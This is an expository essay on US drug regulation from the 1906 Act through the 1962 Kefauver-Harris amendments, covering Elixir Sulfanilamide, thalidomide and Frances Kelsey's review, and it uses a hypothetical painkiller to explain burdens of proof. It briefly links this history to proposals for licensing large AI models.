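# The 1962 Kefauver-Harris Drug Amendments and the Burden of Proof for AI Model Releases

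## What does it mean to put the burden of proof on a drug's maker?

The Kefauver-Harris Drug Amendments, a United States law of October 1962, require a company to show that a new drug is effective as well as safe. The company must also wait for approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the federal agency that oversees medicines, before selling the drug. The law is often described as putting the burden of proof on the drug's maker, although makers had carried part of that burden since 1938, when they first had to file safety tests and the FDA could refuse a drug it judged unsafe. Some people who want stricter rules for artificial intelligence (AI) now cite this history. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for regulating the most capable AI models, draws on aircraft and drug law and would require a regulator's agreement before a firm could train or release a model above a certain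 size.

When a company has a new product and nobody yet knows whether it is safe, the burden of proof determines who has to find out and whether the company may sell it in the meantime. A law can be strict about one of these and loose about the other, as American drug law was for twenty-four years.

### The four parts

Lawyers divide the burden of proof into a burden of production, which is the duty to generate and submit the evidence, and a burden of persuasion, which falls on the party that loses if the evidence is inconclusive. The standard of proof sets how strong the evidence must be to meet the burden of persuasion. These rules are nearly enough in a courtroom, because a judge or jury eventually decides. But an agency may not get to every application, so a law on new products also needs a default on silence, which is a rule on whether the product may be sold if the regulator makes no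 decision in time. If the product cannot be sold until the regulator approves it, the law requires premarket approval.

Suppose a company has developed a painkiller called Verafen. Drug law calls the company the sponsor, meaning the party that applies to sell the drug and is responsible for its testing. The company has tested Verafen at two hospitals on 600 patients, giving half the drug and half a placebo. Three of the 300 patients on Verafen suffered liver damage, compared with one of the 300 on the placebo. If Verafen were harmless, each of the four injuries would be equally likely to occur in either group, so three or more would occur in the Verafen group 5 times in 16 by chance. These figures therefore can't show whether Verafen triples the risk of liver damage or has no effect on it.

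Under a strict rule, the sponsor must test Verafen, hand over every result, and convince the regulator with strong evidence that the drug does not damage the liver. It cannot sell the drug without an answer from the regulator. The regulator reads the file, remains unconvinced and refuses approval, so Verafen stays off the market.

If the burden of persuasion alone shifts to the regulator, the regulator has to show that Verafen damages the liver. It cannot, because the observed pattern would occur by chance 5 times in 16, so the drug goes on sale.

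Alternatively, the law could leave the burden of persuasion with the sponsor but lower the standard of proof. If the sponsor needed only a reasonable basis for thinking the drug safe, then 297 patients without liver damage, and a difference from placebo that may be due to chance, would probably be enough.

The effect of the burden of production is harder to see. Suppose the sponsor must still convince the regulator, to the same high standard, but may choose which results to send. All three injured Verafen patients were at the second hospital, and the one injured patient on the dummy pill was at the first. The sponsor sends only the first hospital's results, which show no liver damage among patients on Verafen and one case among those on the dummy pill. The regulator has no trial of its own, so it approves the drug.

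The default on silence matters if the regulator is short of staff and the deadline passes before anyone opens the file. Under the strict rule, the company still cannot sell Verafen. If only the default were changed, the company could start selling the next morning, even though no official had read about the three injuries recorded in the file.

None of these rules is correct in the abstract. If Verafen does harm the liver, every version but the strict one has produced a wrong approval. If Verafen is harmless and relieves pain that other drugs do not, the strict rule has wrongly kept a good medicine from patients. More data would help avoid either mistake, which is one reason to care who has to collect it. The usual argument for making the sponsor collect it is that the sponsor knows the drug best. In *Wyeth v Levine*, a 2009 case about a warning label, the U.S. Supreme Court noted that manufacturers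 have "superior access to information about their drugs", while the FDA had limited resources to watch over 11,000 of them. The Court was mainly concerned with drugs already in use, but the point is at least as strong for a drug that nobody outside the company has handled. However, the sponsor also has a financial stake in the answer, so requiring it to test the drug does little good unless it must also disclose the results.

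### The 1906 Act

American law at first put the burden of proof on the government. Under the Food and Drugs Act of 1906, a company could sell a medicine without filing an application or testing it. Once the medicine was on sale, the government could go to court, where it had to prove that the drug was adulterated, which roughly meant weaker or less pure than the standard it was sold under, or misbranded, which meant that its label was false or misleading.

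Cavers, a Duke University law professor who had helped to draft the replacement for the 1906 Act, described the FDA under the old law as a policing organisation that acted after the event. In *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938*, he admitted to being a biased judge of the new law, but the gaps he listed in the old one are mostly matters of statute and court record. The largest was that the 1906 Act did not ban harmful drugs. If a lethal medicine matched its own stated strength and carried no false label, the FDA could not stop its distribution.

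Claims to cure disease were hardly easier to attack. In 1911 the Supreme Court held that the misbranding rule did not cover them. Congress amended the law the next year to cover them, but only where the government could prove a claim both false and fraudulent. As Cavers pointed out, this protected ignorant sellers who believed in their own worthless remedies. Banbar, an extract of horsetail weed, was one such remedy. The weed itself was harmless, but a diabetic who took it in place of insulin would die. Banbar's producer was tried and acquitted. Another product, B & M, was first sold as a horse liniment and later as a cure for tuberculosis and most other human ills. The government needed ten years and 75,000 dollars to get the tuberculosis claims off the label.

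So the government carried the burden of production and the burden of persuasion, and for a claimed cure it also had to prove the seller's state of mind. By default, a drug could be sold from the first day. Reformers did not at first propose to reverse this completely. The bill that Cavers and a group of FDA officials and lawyers drafted in 1933 would have outlawed claims "contrary to the general agreement of medical opinion". Cavers conceded that the government would still lose where doctors had reached no such agreement. The group also did not propose a general licensing system for drugs. Cavers thought that Congress would not have passed one, and he doubted that anyone yet knew how to solve the scientific problems of running it.

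### Elixir sulfanilamide

The drug trade, the apple growers and much of the press opposed the 1933 bill or were indifferent to it. It had been in committee for four years when a poisoning occurred.

Sulfanilamide was a new and very effective drug against streptococcal infections, and patients had taken it safely as tablets and powder. In June 1937, a salesman for the S. E. Massengill Company of Bristol, Tennessee, reported that customers in the southern states wanted it as a liquid (Ballentine, 1981, *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death*). The company's chief chemist, Harold Watkins, found that it dissolved in diethylene glycol, a chemical normally used as antifreeze. The company's laboratory approved the mixture's flavour, appearance and fragrance, and the company sent out 633 shipments. No one tested the mixture for toxicity, which the law did not require.

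The first shipments left in early September. On 11 October doctors in Tulsa, Oklahoma, reported deaths to the American Medical Association, whose laboratory identified the poison. A physician in New York told the FDA three days later. The agency assigned almost all of its 239 field inspectors and chemists to recovering the bottles. Massengill had already sent telegrams asking for the product back, but they didn't mention that it could kill, so the FDA had to insist on a second, blunter message. Inspectors went through thousands of order slips and traced patients from prescriptions marked with little more than a first name. In South Carolina one inspector found a partly full bottle on a fresh grave, where the family had laid it with the dead man's spoons and dishes. The searchers recovered 234 gallons and a pint of the 240 gallons, and patients had drunk the rest, a little under six gallons.

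Estimates of the death toll rose as the records improved. Cavers, writing in 1938, knew of at least 73 deaths and thought there might have been more than 90. Ballentine reports more than 100 dead in 15 states, many of them children with sore throats. Akst, in *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937*, reports that 105 patients were poisoned.

The government could charge the company only with misbranding, because an "elixir" was by definition a solution in alcohol and this one contained none. Ballentine notes that if Massengill had called it a "solution", the FDA would have had no legal authority to seize any of it. EBSCO's *Prescription Elixir Causes More than One Hundred Deaths* records a fine of 26,000 dollars. The firm's owner denied any responsibility, and Watkins killed himself.

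The evidence on Verafen was inconclusive, but the elixir's danger was easy to establish. A few animal tests would have exposed the solvent, and medical journals had already reported that it damaged the kidneys. Nobody had a legal duty to gather these facts, so the gap in the law was in the burden of production. The pending reform would not have filled that gap. Cavers thought the disaster quite possible even under any of the earlier bills, which would have given the FDA a better ground for seizing the elixir, but only once it was on the market.

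### The 1938 Act and its clock

Congress now added a section on new drugs to the bill and considered two versions of it. The Senate passed one without debate in May 1938. It would have kept a new drug off the market unless its packer held a notice from the Secretary of Agriculture, whose department then housed the FDA, finding that the drug was "not unsafe for use". That would have been premarket approval, or close to it. The House version, which became law, included a time limit.

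Section 505 of the U.S. *Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act* (1938) barred anyone from shipping a new drug across state lines without an "effective" application. A drug was new if qualified experts did not generally recognise it as safe, unless it had been subject to the 1906 Act and kept the same claims on its label. The application had to contain full reports of the investigations into the drug's safety, its ingredients and composition, the manufacturing methods, any samples the Secretary asked for, and the proposed label. It became effective automatically on the sixtieth day after filing, though the Secretary could postpone that date by written notice to as late as the 180th day. To stop the drug, he had to give the sponsor notice and the chance of a hearing, then issue an order refusing the application before it became effective.

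The grounds for that order favored the regulator. The Secretary had to refuse an application if the tests showed the drug to be unsafe, if they did "not show that such drug is safe", if the sponsor had left out reasonably applicable tests, or if he had too little information to decide whether the drug was safe. From 1938 onwards, the sponsor therefore carried both the burden of production and the burden of persuasion on safety, and inconclusive data were enough reason to refuse. U.S. Congress' *Drug Amendments of 1962* (1962) repeated these grounds word for word and added others.

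The rule that an application took effect if officials did nothing weakened them. Doubts about a drug kept it off the market only if an official issued an order, or at least a notice of postponement, in time. Once the application had taken effect, the burden of persuasion shifted to the Secretary. To suspend it, he had to find that clinical experience or newly applicable tests "show that such drug is unsafe", unless he could point to an untrue statement in the application. On day 59, the Secretary must refuse Verafen, because three liver injuries against one do not show that it is safe. If he has done nothing by day 61, the drug stays on sale, because the same figures do not show that it is unsafe.

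Under the 1938 Act, a drug application took effect after a set period unless the government stopped it, so *Certified Safe* uses an understandable shorthand when it describes the Act as making firms submit safety evidence to gain approval to sell. Congress recognised the difference in 1962. When it began requiring actual approval, it included a transitional clause, which GovInfo reproduces, to turn "effective" applications into approved ones. The old rule still applied when the application for thalidomide, the sedative that caused severe birth defects abroad, reached the FDA in September 1960.

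The 1938 Act also did not explicitly require a sponsor to show that its drug worked. In FDA's *50th Anniversary of the Kefauver-Harris Drug Amendments of 1962*, the agency's historian John Swann says that in selected cases FDA held that a drug could not be safe unless it was effective. That reasoning fits a drug like Banbar, which was dangerous because patients took it instead of an effective treatment. But this was the agency's own interpretation of the law, and usually an ineffective new drug with clean safety tests could still go on sale on the sixtieth day.

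The government could still pursue a false claim of cure as misbranding, and the 1938 Act made this easier by removing the need to prove fraud. But the government still had to find the evidence, bring the case and win it, all while the drug remained on sale.

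## How did thalidomide lead to the 1962 law?

The 1962 law began as an attempt to lower the price of medicines. Senator Estes Kefauver, a Democrat from Tennessee, introduced the bill in April 1961, when few Americans had heard of thalidomide. In July 1962 a Senate committee sent it to the floor without the parts that would have cut prices. That same month, American newspapers reported that thalidomide, a sedative sold across Europe, had caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, and the bill became law within three months.

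### The hearings on drug prices

Kefauver chaired the Senate's Subcommittee on Antitrust and Monopoly, whose staff began studying the drug industry in early 1959. The subcommittee held its first hearing on 7 December that year. Kefauver later said in a speech printed in the Congressional Record (1962) that prescription drugs differ from other goods because "he who orders does not buy and he who buys does not order". A doctor writes a brand name on the prescription, and the patient must pay that brand's price. Hospitals that ordered a drug by its generic name sometimes paid half or a third of the brand's price. The federal government sometimes paid a tenth, even where the same company made both versions.

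The inquiry soon went beyond prices. In May 1960 the senators looked into Henry Welch, who had run the FDA's antibiotics section. He had received about $280,000 from a magazine he half owned, earned from article reprints sold to the companies he was supposed to regulate. The senators also found companies that promoted addictive drugs to doctors without mentioning side effects, and others that denied side effects their drugs had.

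Kefauver introduced his bill, S. 1552, on 12 April 1961. Much of it dealt with the FDA's powers, but it also had three patent provisions, which he expected to bring prices down. The most far-reaching, compulsory licensing, would have required drug patent owners to let competitors make their drugs in return for a royalty. Kefauver later offered a narrower version. A competitor could apply for a licence after three years and would pay a royalty of 8 per cent, but only if the Federal Trade Commission found that the manufacturer was charging druggists more than five times its production and research costs.

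Another provision would have made it harder to patent a slightly altered version of an existing drug. Officials would have considered whether the change had any therapeutic effect, and an early draft gave the final decision to the Secretary of Health, Education and Welfare, whose department included the FDA. The third provision would have made companies file their agreements about drug patents with the Patent Office. Kefauver had found that when several companies claimed the same invention, they often agreed that one would take the patent and license the others, and then all charged the same high price.

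During the investigation, the manufacturers opposed everything the subcommittee proposed. Once there was a bill, they accepted about three-quarters of it, by Kefauver's estimate, while the American Medical Association's witnesses said they could support none of it. The subcommittee approved a revised version in March 1962 by five votes to three, along party lines. The full Judiciary Committee then removed all three patent provisions. Its chairman, James Eastland of Mississippi, said that compulsory licensing would reduce companies' incentive to take the risks of research. The only section on patents that remained allowed the Patent Office to ask the health department for advice.

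President Kennedy had already signalled that he would accept a bill without compulsory licensing for the time being. In a letter to Eastland on 10 April 1962, he wrote that he hoped further study of licensing would not delay the rest of the bill, which would "assure the reliability and effectiveness of drugs placed on the market". He also wanted the health department to be able to withdraw a drug if there was substantial doubt that it was safe or effective. In May, Representative Oren Harris of Arkansas introduced a similar bill in the House on the FDA's recommendation. So before thalidomide reached the front pages, the FDA was seeking new drug legislation and the President had specifically asked for an effectiveness rule.

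### Thalidomide in Europe

Thalidomide went on sale in West Germany in October 1957. Its maker, Chemie Grünenthal, had found that it helped people sleep and seemed to have no side effects or dangerous dose. According to Tantibanchachai's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*, companies were marketing it in 46 countries by the end of the decade, and it sold almost as well as aspirin. People took it for colds, coughs, asthma and nerves, and some doctors recommended a liquid form to calm children. When research suggested that it relieved morning sickness, doctors began giving it to pregnant women.

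In 1960 German medical journals carried reports of nerve inflammation in people who had taken thalidomide for a long time. The damage to unborn children took longer to trace. Widukind Lenz, a German paediatrician, sent questionnaires to the parents of deformed infants and to their doctors, and found that about a fifth of the mothers had taken the drug. When he asked the parents about it by name, half reported using it. He told Grünenthal of his suspicion on 15 November 1961 and announced it at a medical meeting five days later. William McBride, an obstetrician in Australia, had independently suspected the same thing.

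Many of the children had shortened or missing arms and legs, and others had damage to their ears, hearts or other organs. Tantibanchachai puts the number harmed worldwide at more than 10,000.

### Kelsey's review

The William S. Merrell Company, which held the American licence for thalidomide, filed its new drug application on 12 September 1960 under the brand name Kevadon. The FDA gave it to Frances Kelsey, a physician and pharmacologist it had just hired. According to FDA's *Celebrating 50 Years of Drug Regulations*, she found that the application had little clinical evidence and, in particular, lacked data on chronic toxicity, the harm a drug does over long use. Much of what Merrell had sent consisted of doctors' favourable impressions of the drug. Since people take sleeping pills night after night, evidence from short use could not show whether thalidomide was safe.

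Kelsey then came across the reports of nerve damage. During the war she had worked on malaria drugs and learned that some substances pass through the placenta, so she also asked for evidence that thalidomide would not harm a fetus. Nobody at the FDA, including Kelsey, knew that it caused birth defects. She objected that Merrell had not shown the drug to be safe, which was a ground for refusal under the 1938 Act.

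The Act's deadlines made this objection hard to sustain. Merrell's application was due to take effect on 11 November 1960, and without a formal refusal the FDA could postpone it only until 11 March 1961. Lenz did not raise the alarm until eight months later.

Kelsey got around the limit by treating the application as incomplete. The Act required full reports of a drug's safety tests, so the sixty-day period did not start for an application without them. Each time Merrell sent more material, a new period began, and Kelsey again found the material inadequate and asked for more. The company complained to her superiors, who supported her. She continued this for over a year, until the news from Germany ended any chance of approval, and Merrell withdrew the application in March 1962.

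The sponsor's burden of persuasion therefore worked as intended, but only because Kelsey refused to let the deadline pass. Helen Taussig, the Johns Hopkins cardiologist whose work brought the disaster to Kefauver's attention, was convinced that the American system would have approved the drug for widespread use. Senator Hubert Humphrey of Minnesota said it had been kept off the market "by chance", according to *Senate Hearing on Thalidomide Called by Sen. Humphrey*. Both somewhat understated the role of the law, which gave Kelsey adequate grounds to object, but they were right that she had little support. Humphrey told the Senate that the FDA's New Drug Division had twelve members and received about 365 applications a year, or roughly thirty for each member.

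Kefauver also listed drugs that had reached the market under the same Act and then had to be withdrawn. Some had caused cataracts, blood disorders or kidney disease, and some had killed people. He said several had gone on sale because the FDA's time limit expired before it could gather the information it needed.

### The "investigation"

While Kelsey was holding up the application, Merrell sent Kevadon to doctors across the country. It relied on an exemption in the 1938 Act, which required the Secretary to exempt new drugs from the ban on unapproved sales as far as was necessary for investigational use. According to Tantibanchachai, more than 2.5 million tablets went to over 1,200 physicians and through them to about 20,000 patients. That is around 125 tablets per patient, which looks more like ordinary prescribing than a controlled experiment.

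At least 207 of the patients were pregnant. The FDA did not know how far the drug had spread, and its count of the doctors changed as it searched for them. It announced 1,229 on 30 July 1962. Less than three weeks later, Representative Morris Udall of Arizona gave the figure as 1,248 in *Thalidomide* (Udall, 1962), a newsletter to his constituents, and wrote that there was "nothing illegal about this procedure".

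No law required the doctors to record which patients received the pills or to follow up with them. The imaginary Verafen trial had only 600 patients, but it would have produced more usable evidence than Merrell's 20,000 because it recorded who took the drug and what happened to them.

The same gap affects the estimate of American victims. The FDA linked 17 births of deformed infants in the United States to thalidomide. It had to work out, months later, who had taken an often unrecorded drug early in pregnancy, so the figure is better read as the number of cases it could confirm. Jennifer Vanderbes argues in *Wonder Drug* (2023) that the drug circulated much more widely in the United States, and harmed many more children there, than is usually reported.

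### From the newspapers to the statute book

Kefauver later said that his bill was losing momentum in the summer of 1962. In July he alerted the press to thalidomide to revive the bill. *The Washington Post* put Kelsey on its front page as the FDA "heroine" who had kept a bad drug off the market, and the public learned that Merrell had nevertheless been distributing it for months. The FDA began trying to recover the tablets nationwide. According to the FDA's *Kefauver-Harris Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development*, Kennedy warned Americans at a press conference that they might have some in their medicine cabinets.

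The Judiciary Committee had sent its version of S. 1552 to the Senate on 19 July. In early August Kennedy sent Eastland seven amendments to strengthen the bill, and the committee met repeatedly from 6 August to consider them. On 20 August it voted unanimously for a revised text, which replaced the July version before the Senate debated the bill. The new text kept the old bill number, so Kefauver had no need to reintroduce his legislation, although the FDA's later account says he did so at this point.

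Kefauver told the Senate on 23 August that he endorsed the new text, though it was weaker than his original bill in most respects and weaker in some than what Kennedy had asked for. He also offered an amendment that would let the FDA require animal tests before a company gave a new drug to people, arguing that tests on rabbits would have revealed what thalidomide did. The Senate accepted this amendment. It rejected his attempt to restore a measure on prices, according to the *New York Times* article *Senate Approves Drug Safety Bill; Vote Unanimous*.

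Official records show that nobody voted against the bill in the Senate or House roll call, although some reference works give the votes as 78 to 22 and 347 to 88. The Senate passed S. 1552 by 78 to 0 on 23 August, and the 22 absent senators all sent word that they would have voted yes. In the House, Voteview's *87th Congress > House > Vote 226* lists a vote of 347 to 0 on 4 October to approve the final text negotiated by the two chambers. The 88 supposed opponents are probably members who did not vote, since 347 and 88 add up to 435, about the size of the House.

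The bill left committee on 19 July 1962, after the thalidomide story broke. That date is sometimes given for its introduction, but Kefauver had introduced it fifteen months earlier. Both houses passed it unanimously, as the FDA says, but the House's final vote was on 4 October, two days after the date the FDA gives for passage. Kennedy signed the law on 10 October with Kelsey looking on.

### Did the remedy match the harm?

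After the Senate vote, Paul Douglas of Illinois said that the tragedies had proved Kefauver right, and asked, "can mankind educate itself only by disaster and tragedy?" This became the usual account of the law, but it leaves out Kefauver's effort to lower drug prices. Thalidomide was not evidence that drugs cost too much, and his price measures failed even after the disaster. Thalidomide is also poor evidence for the law's best-known rule, that a company must show its drug works.

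Thalidomide was an effective sedative, and the doctors who gave it for morning sickness had some evidence that it helped. If the 1938 Act had required proof of effectiveness, Merrell might have had to run better trials, but a trial of a sleeping pill would have measured how well people slept. It would not have shown what the drug did to a fetus unless the company had enrolled women early in pregnancy and followed their babies. Kelsey held up the application on safety grounds, which the 1938 Act already allowed.

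The disaster exposed two other weaknesses. First, a new drug could go on sale if the FDA did not object in time, so a less stubborn reviewer could have let Kevadon through by doing nothing. The 1962 law required the FDA to approve a drug before it could be sold. Second, most of the harm in the United States occurred during testing, and stricter approval rules would not have protected patients who received Kevadon at that stage. The law therefore also gave the FDA new powers over experimental drugs.

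Officials found the second weakness harder to close. In August 1962 the health department proposed new regulations on testing drugs in people, and George Larrick, the FDA commissioner, told Humphrey's subcommittee that he believed companies would have to wait ten days after submitting their evidence. A week later he wrote that he had been mistaken, and that a company could begin as soon as it had notified the FDA, unless the FDA stopped it. Humphrey complained that the agency's "silence will give consent" and that its files were in a sorry mess. Congress then gave the Secretary authority to demand animal tests before any human ones. But the Act itself set no waiting period, so although companies now needed the FDA's approval to sell a drug, the Act did not require them to get it before testing one in people.

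The bill addressed effectiveness for reasons that had little to do with thalidomide. Kefauver told the Senate that doctors who believed a maker's claims might prescribe a safe but useless drug instead of an older one that worked. Abraham Ribicoff, who had been Kennedy's health secretary, had pointed out that makers of drugs for hogs and other animals had been required since 1913 to show that their products worked, but makers of drugs for people had not. Effectiveness was also connected to prices, as the patent provisions had made explicit. A company could charge more for a new version of an old drug even if it was no better, and doctors and patients could not easily tell whether it was.

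These are good arguments for an effectiveness rule, and they had persuaded Kennedy by April, but it is less clear that they would have persuaded Congress. Some drug law might well have passed without the disaster, because the bill that left committee on 19 July already covered, according to Eastland, every recommendation in Kennedy's April letter except one on barbiturates and amphetamines. But Kefauver thought his bill was in trouble, and Time's *Medicine* (1962), which had little sympathy for him, credited the reform's passage to the national shock over thalidomide rather than to his three-year investigation. The change in the Senate is consistent with that, since the subcommittee had split five to three in March and by late August no senator was willing to vote no.

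Supporters of the rule can still reply that effectiveness matters to safety, because the acceptable risk depends on how much the patient stands to gain. In July 1998 the FDA approved thalidomide for an inflammatory complication of leprosy, on condition that doctors and patients registered and that women took pregnancy tests and used two forms of contraception. The drug was as dangerous to a fetus as it had been in 1960, but treating this complication could justify the risk for some patients in a way that a new sleeping pill could not. This is a reason for regulators to consider safety and effectiveness together, but it does not show that Kelsey needed to consider effectiveness in 1960, when Merrell had not shown that the drug was safe.

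## What did the 1962 amendments change?

The amendments, Public Law 87-781, rewrote the new-drug section of the 1938 Act, now 21 U.S.C. 355. They required sponsors, who already had to prove that a new drug was safe, to prove that it was effective too. They also ended the sale of new drugs without the FDA's approval.

### One application under two laws

Suppose the sponsor of Verafen, the imaginary painkiller, files a new drug application on 1 March 1961. The application is the evidence a company submits to the FDA for permission to sell a drug. It contains the 600-patient trial, the manufacturing methods and a proposed label claiming that Verafen relieves pain after surgery. The 1938 Act does not require any reports on whether that claim is true.

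The application will take effect on 30 April, the sixtieth day, unless the Secretary writes to postpone it, and he can postpone it only to 28 August. To refuse it because of the liver injuries, he has to notify the sponsor, offer it a hearing and issue an order of refusal before the application takes effect (U.S. Congress, 1938). If his staff first notice the injuries in early August, they have less than four weeks for all of this, including any hearing.

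Suppose the sponsor files on 1 March 1963 instead. The application must include full reports on whether Verafen is effective. By 28 August the Secretary must either approve it or offer the sponsor a hearing. If he does neither, he has missed a legal deadline, but the sponsor still cannot sell Verafen. The sponsor also cannot appeal against the delay under the new drug section, which allows appeals only from orders that refuse or withdraw approval.

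If the Secretary sends his notice on the last day, the sponsor has until 27 September to ask for a hearing, which must start by 26 December unless both sides agree otherwise. The Secretary then has ninety days from the date he sets for final briefs to issue his order, and a sponsor that loses has sixty days to go to a federal court of appeals. In 1961, the regulator lost its chance to refuse a drug if the hearing ran long. Now Verafen stays off the market throughout, and the sponsor loses sales while it waits.

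The Secretary must refuse the application if any of six grounds applies. Four come from the 1938 Act. Three of those concern safety, and the other concerns manufacturing methods that cannot keep the drug pure and at the right strength. Congress added two more in 1962, that the drug lacks "substantial evidence" of its claimed effect and that its label is false or misleading in any particular. If none of the six applies, the Secretary must approve the drug. He cannot reject Verafen because it is expensive or because pharmacies already stock an equally good painkiller.

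The liver injuries are enough for the Secretary to refuse Verafen in either 1961 or 1963, if someone reads the file in time. To see what the effectiveness rule changes on its own, suppose a larger trial finds that Verafen does not harm the liver, but nobody in either trial recorded how much pain the patients felt. The Secretary then has no ground to refuse the drug in 1961, but he has to refuse it in 1963 because there is no evidence that it relieves pain.

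Before 1962, the FDA sometimes considered a drug's effectiveness when judging its safety. According to a Congressional Research Service history of food and drug law, FDA Commissioner Larrick testified in 1964 that many drugs were so dangerous that the agency would have had to reject them unless they were lifesaving or otherwise very beneficial. If tests showed no safety problems with a painkiller, the agency could not use this reasoning to consider whether it worked.

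| | 1938 Act | After the 1962 amendments |
|---|---|---|
| **Burden of production** | The sponsor submits full reports on safety. | The sponsor submits full reports on safety and effectiveness. |
| **Burden of persuasion before sale** | The sponsor carries it on safety. The government must disprove a claimed effect, usually after sale begins. | The sponsor carries it on both. |
| **Standard of proof** | Adequate tests, by all reasonably applicable methods, must show the drug to be safe. | The same for safety. For effectiveness, substantial evidence from adequate and well-controlled investigations. |
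| **Default on silence** | The sponsor may sell from the sixtieth day, or the 180th at the latest. | The sponsor may not sell. |
| **Withdrawal for safety** | The Secretary must find that the evidence shows the drug to be unsafe. | New evidence must leave the drug no longer shown to be safe. |

The change in the default mattered less when a reviewer was determined to delay a drug. The Heritage Foundation's *The Drug Regulation Act*, an analysis of a later reform bill, noted that the FDA could in practice extend the old deadline by asking for more information, as Kelsey did with thalidomide. The amendment mattered more for applications that nobody had time to study, such as those for several of the harmful drugs on Kefauver's list.

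Senators also worried that good drugs would be held up in review. Eastland, the Judiciary Committee's chairman, said in the Congressional Record that the 180-day limit and quick hearings would help prevent long delays caused by "bureaucratic inertia". But Congress set no penalty for missing the deadline, and it let the Secretary and the sponsor agree on a longer period. A sponsor has good reason to agree if it would otherwise receive a notice of likely refusal.

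The procedure has since moved further from a fixed deadline. The FDA now has sixty days to decide whether an application is complete enough to review, according to the Code of Federal Regulations. If it decides not to approve the application in its present form, it first sends the sponsor a "complete response letter". Under the rule on *Refusal to approve an application* (2012), the FDA sends the formal notice of a hearing only if the sponsor asks for one. The U.S. Code's *New drugs* still bans selling a new drug without an approval, in almost the same words as in 1962.

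### What counted as substantial evidence

Congress defined substantial evidence as "adequate and well-controlled investigations, including clinical investigations", carried out by experts with the training and experience to judge whether the drug works. Those experts must be able to conclude "fairly and responsibly" from the investigations that the drug will have the effect its label claims.

Congress could instead have used the preponderance of the evidence, the usual standard in American civil lawsuits, which a party meets by showing that its claim is more likely true than not. The Secretary would then have weighed all the evidence for and against Verafen and refused approval if it was evenly balanced. Eastland said the committee had written the test in terms of a lack of substantial evidence because responsible doctors could legitimately disagree about a new drug, and "a majority of so-called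 experts has often been wrong" in condemning one at first.

The 1933 bill had taken nearly the opposite view by using a test of general medical agreement. By 1962 the committee worried that patients might go without a useful drug while waiting for general agreement. This concern about wrongly refusing drugs is surprising in a law that people remember mainly for stopping wrong approvals.

"Substantial" also sets a lower bar than its everyday meaning suggests. In American administrative law, it is a fairly modest test of whether an agency had enough evidence for its decision. Christie, a federal district judge deciding a Social Security case, summed up earlier rulings as requiring "more than a scintilla, but less than a preponderance".

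The new drug section also uses "substantial evidence" in this ordinary sense. If a sponsor appeals a refusal, the court must accept the Secretary's findings of fact as long as substantial evidence supports them. Congress's special definition doesn't apply here because it covers only approval and withdrawal. The ordinary meaning helps the regulator in court, because a judge who would have read Verafen's trials differently must still accept a reasonably supported finding.

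Like the ordinary definition, the special one sets a somewhat modest standard, because it depends on what experts "could" conclude. Suppose ten qualified experts read two careful trials of Verafen. Four conclude that it relieves pain, while six suspect that the benefit came from chance or a flaw in the trials. Verafen would fail if the majority decided, but under the 1962 definition it can pass as long as the four reached their view fairly and responsibly. The six still matter because the Secretary considers all the information before him, and a serious flaw that they identify might mean that nobody could responsibly agree with the four.

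Suppose instead that there are no trials, but 5,000 doctors write that their patients felt better on Verafen, and all ten experts are convinced. Verafen would still fail, because pain after an operation usually fades anyway, and letters about patients who all took the drug cannot show whether it helped or the patients simply healed. Under a preponderance test with no rule about the type of study, the letters might have been enough, since nothing in the file contradicts them. Merrell's application for thalidomide had relied heavily on favourable impressions of this kind.

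A drug's sponsor had to produce a demanding kind of study, but it did not have to persuade most of the medical profession. Congress left later regulations and court cases to define "adequate and well-controlled" and to settle how many investigations were enough. Those answers would determine how strict the rule was in practice.

### Taking a drug off the market

Under the 1938 Act, the burden of persuasion shifted to the Secretary once a drug was on sale. The FDA complained that it could not meet this burden just by showing that new developments had called the drug's safety into question.

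Since 1962 the Secretary has had to withdraw approval if new evidence, read together with the old, shows that the drug "is not shown to be safe". This wording moves that burden back to the sponsor. Suppose the FDA approves Verafen after the larger trial, and two years later several hospitals report patients with liver failure. Some of the patients were heavy drinkers, so nobody can tell what caused their illness. The 1938 wording would leave Verafen on sale, but the 1962 wording requires the Secretary to withdraw it if the reports are serious enough that the whole record no longer shows it to be safe.

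Eastland told the Senate that the manufacturer would continue to have the burden of showing safety, "as he has on the original submission". This is nearly right, but the Secretary needs new evidence, or tests by new methods, before he can withdraw a drug on this ground. He cannot withdraw it just because he judges the original evidence differently than his predecessor did. The burden of production at withdrawal therefore falls partly on the regulator, although other parts of the Act require the manufacturer to report much of what it learns.

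Once a drug is approved, it stays on the market unless the government acts. The Secretary must give notice and offer a hearing before withdrawing approval, and the company can keep selling the drug during this process. Congress made one exception. If the Secretary finds an "imminent hazard to the public health", he can suspend the approval at once and hold an expedited hearing afterwards. Kefauver argued that this power would have let the government remove thalidomide immediately if it had reached the American market. Eastland called the power a "potentially lethal weapon" and hoped that the Secretary would consult the manufacturer and outside experts before using it. Only the Secretary, or someone acting in his place, can order a suspension, and neither can delegate the decision to FDA staff.

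The Secretary must also withdraw a drug if new information leaves it without substantial evidence of effectiveness. For the first two years, the FDA could not withdraw a drug on this ground alone if it already had an application in effect under the 1938 Act, but any new claim on its label had to meet the new standard at once. Older drugs that had never needed an application could keep their existing claims without proving them. About ten years later, the Congressional Research Service noted that the FDA was still reviewing the drugs introduced between 1938 and 1962.

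### Trials, factories and advertisements

The amendments also covered the period before a sponsor applies for approval. Congress kept the exemption for drugs under investigation, which Merrell had used to distribute thalidomide, but listed conditions the Secretary could attach to it. He could require reports of animal tests before a trial in people began. He could require each doctor in the trial to agree in writing to supervise the patients personally and not to pass the drug on to anyone else. He could also require the sponsor to keep records of the results and report them to the Secretary.

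The Secretary could choose whether to impose these conditions. Eastland said that the FDA could already have imposed rules on records and reports under the old law and had recently issued some, so this change partly confirmed an existing power.

The amendments directed the Secretary to require drug sponsors, by regulation, to get a promise from the doctors running their trials. The doctors had to promise to tell patients that the drug was experimental and to get consent from them or their representatives. This applied to patients in the comparison group as well as those who received the drug. But doctors did not have to ask for consent if they thought it "not feasible" or, in their professional judgment, contrary to the patient's best interests.

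The second exception is very wide. The Act would allow a doctor testing Verafen to keep a nervous patient from knowing that the pills were experimental if the doctor thought the patient would recover better that way. Nobody else had to agree with the decision, even if the doctor was keen to finish the trial. Congress relied on the investigator's opinion about whether a patient needed to be asked, even though it did not trust a company's own opinion that its drug worked.

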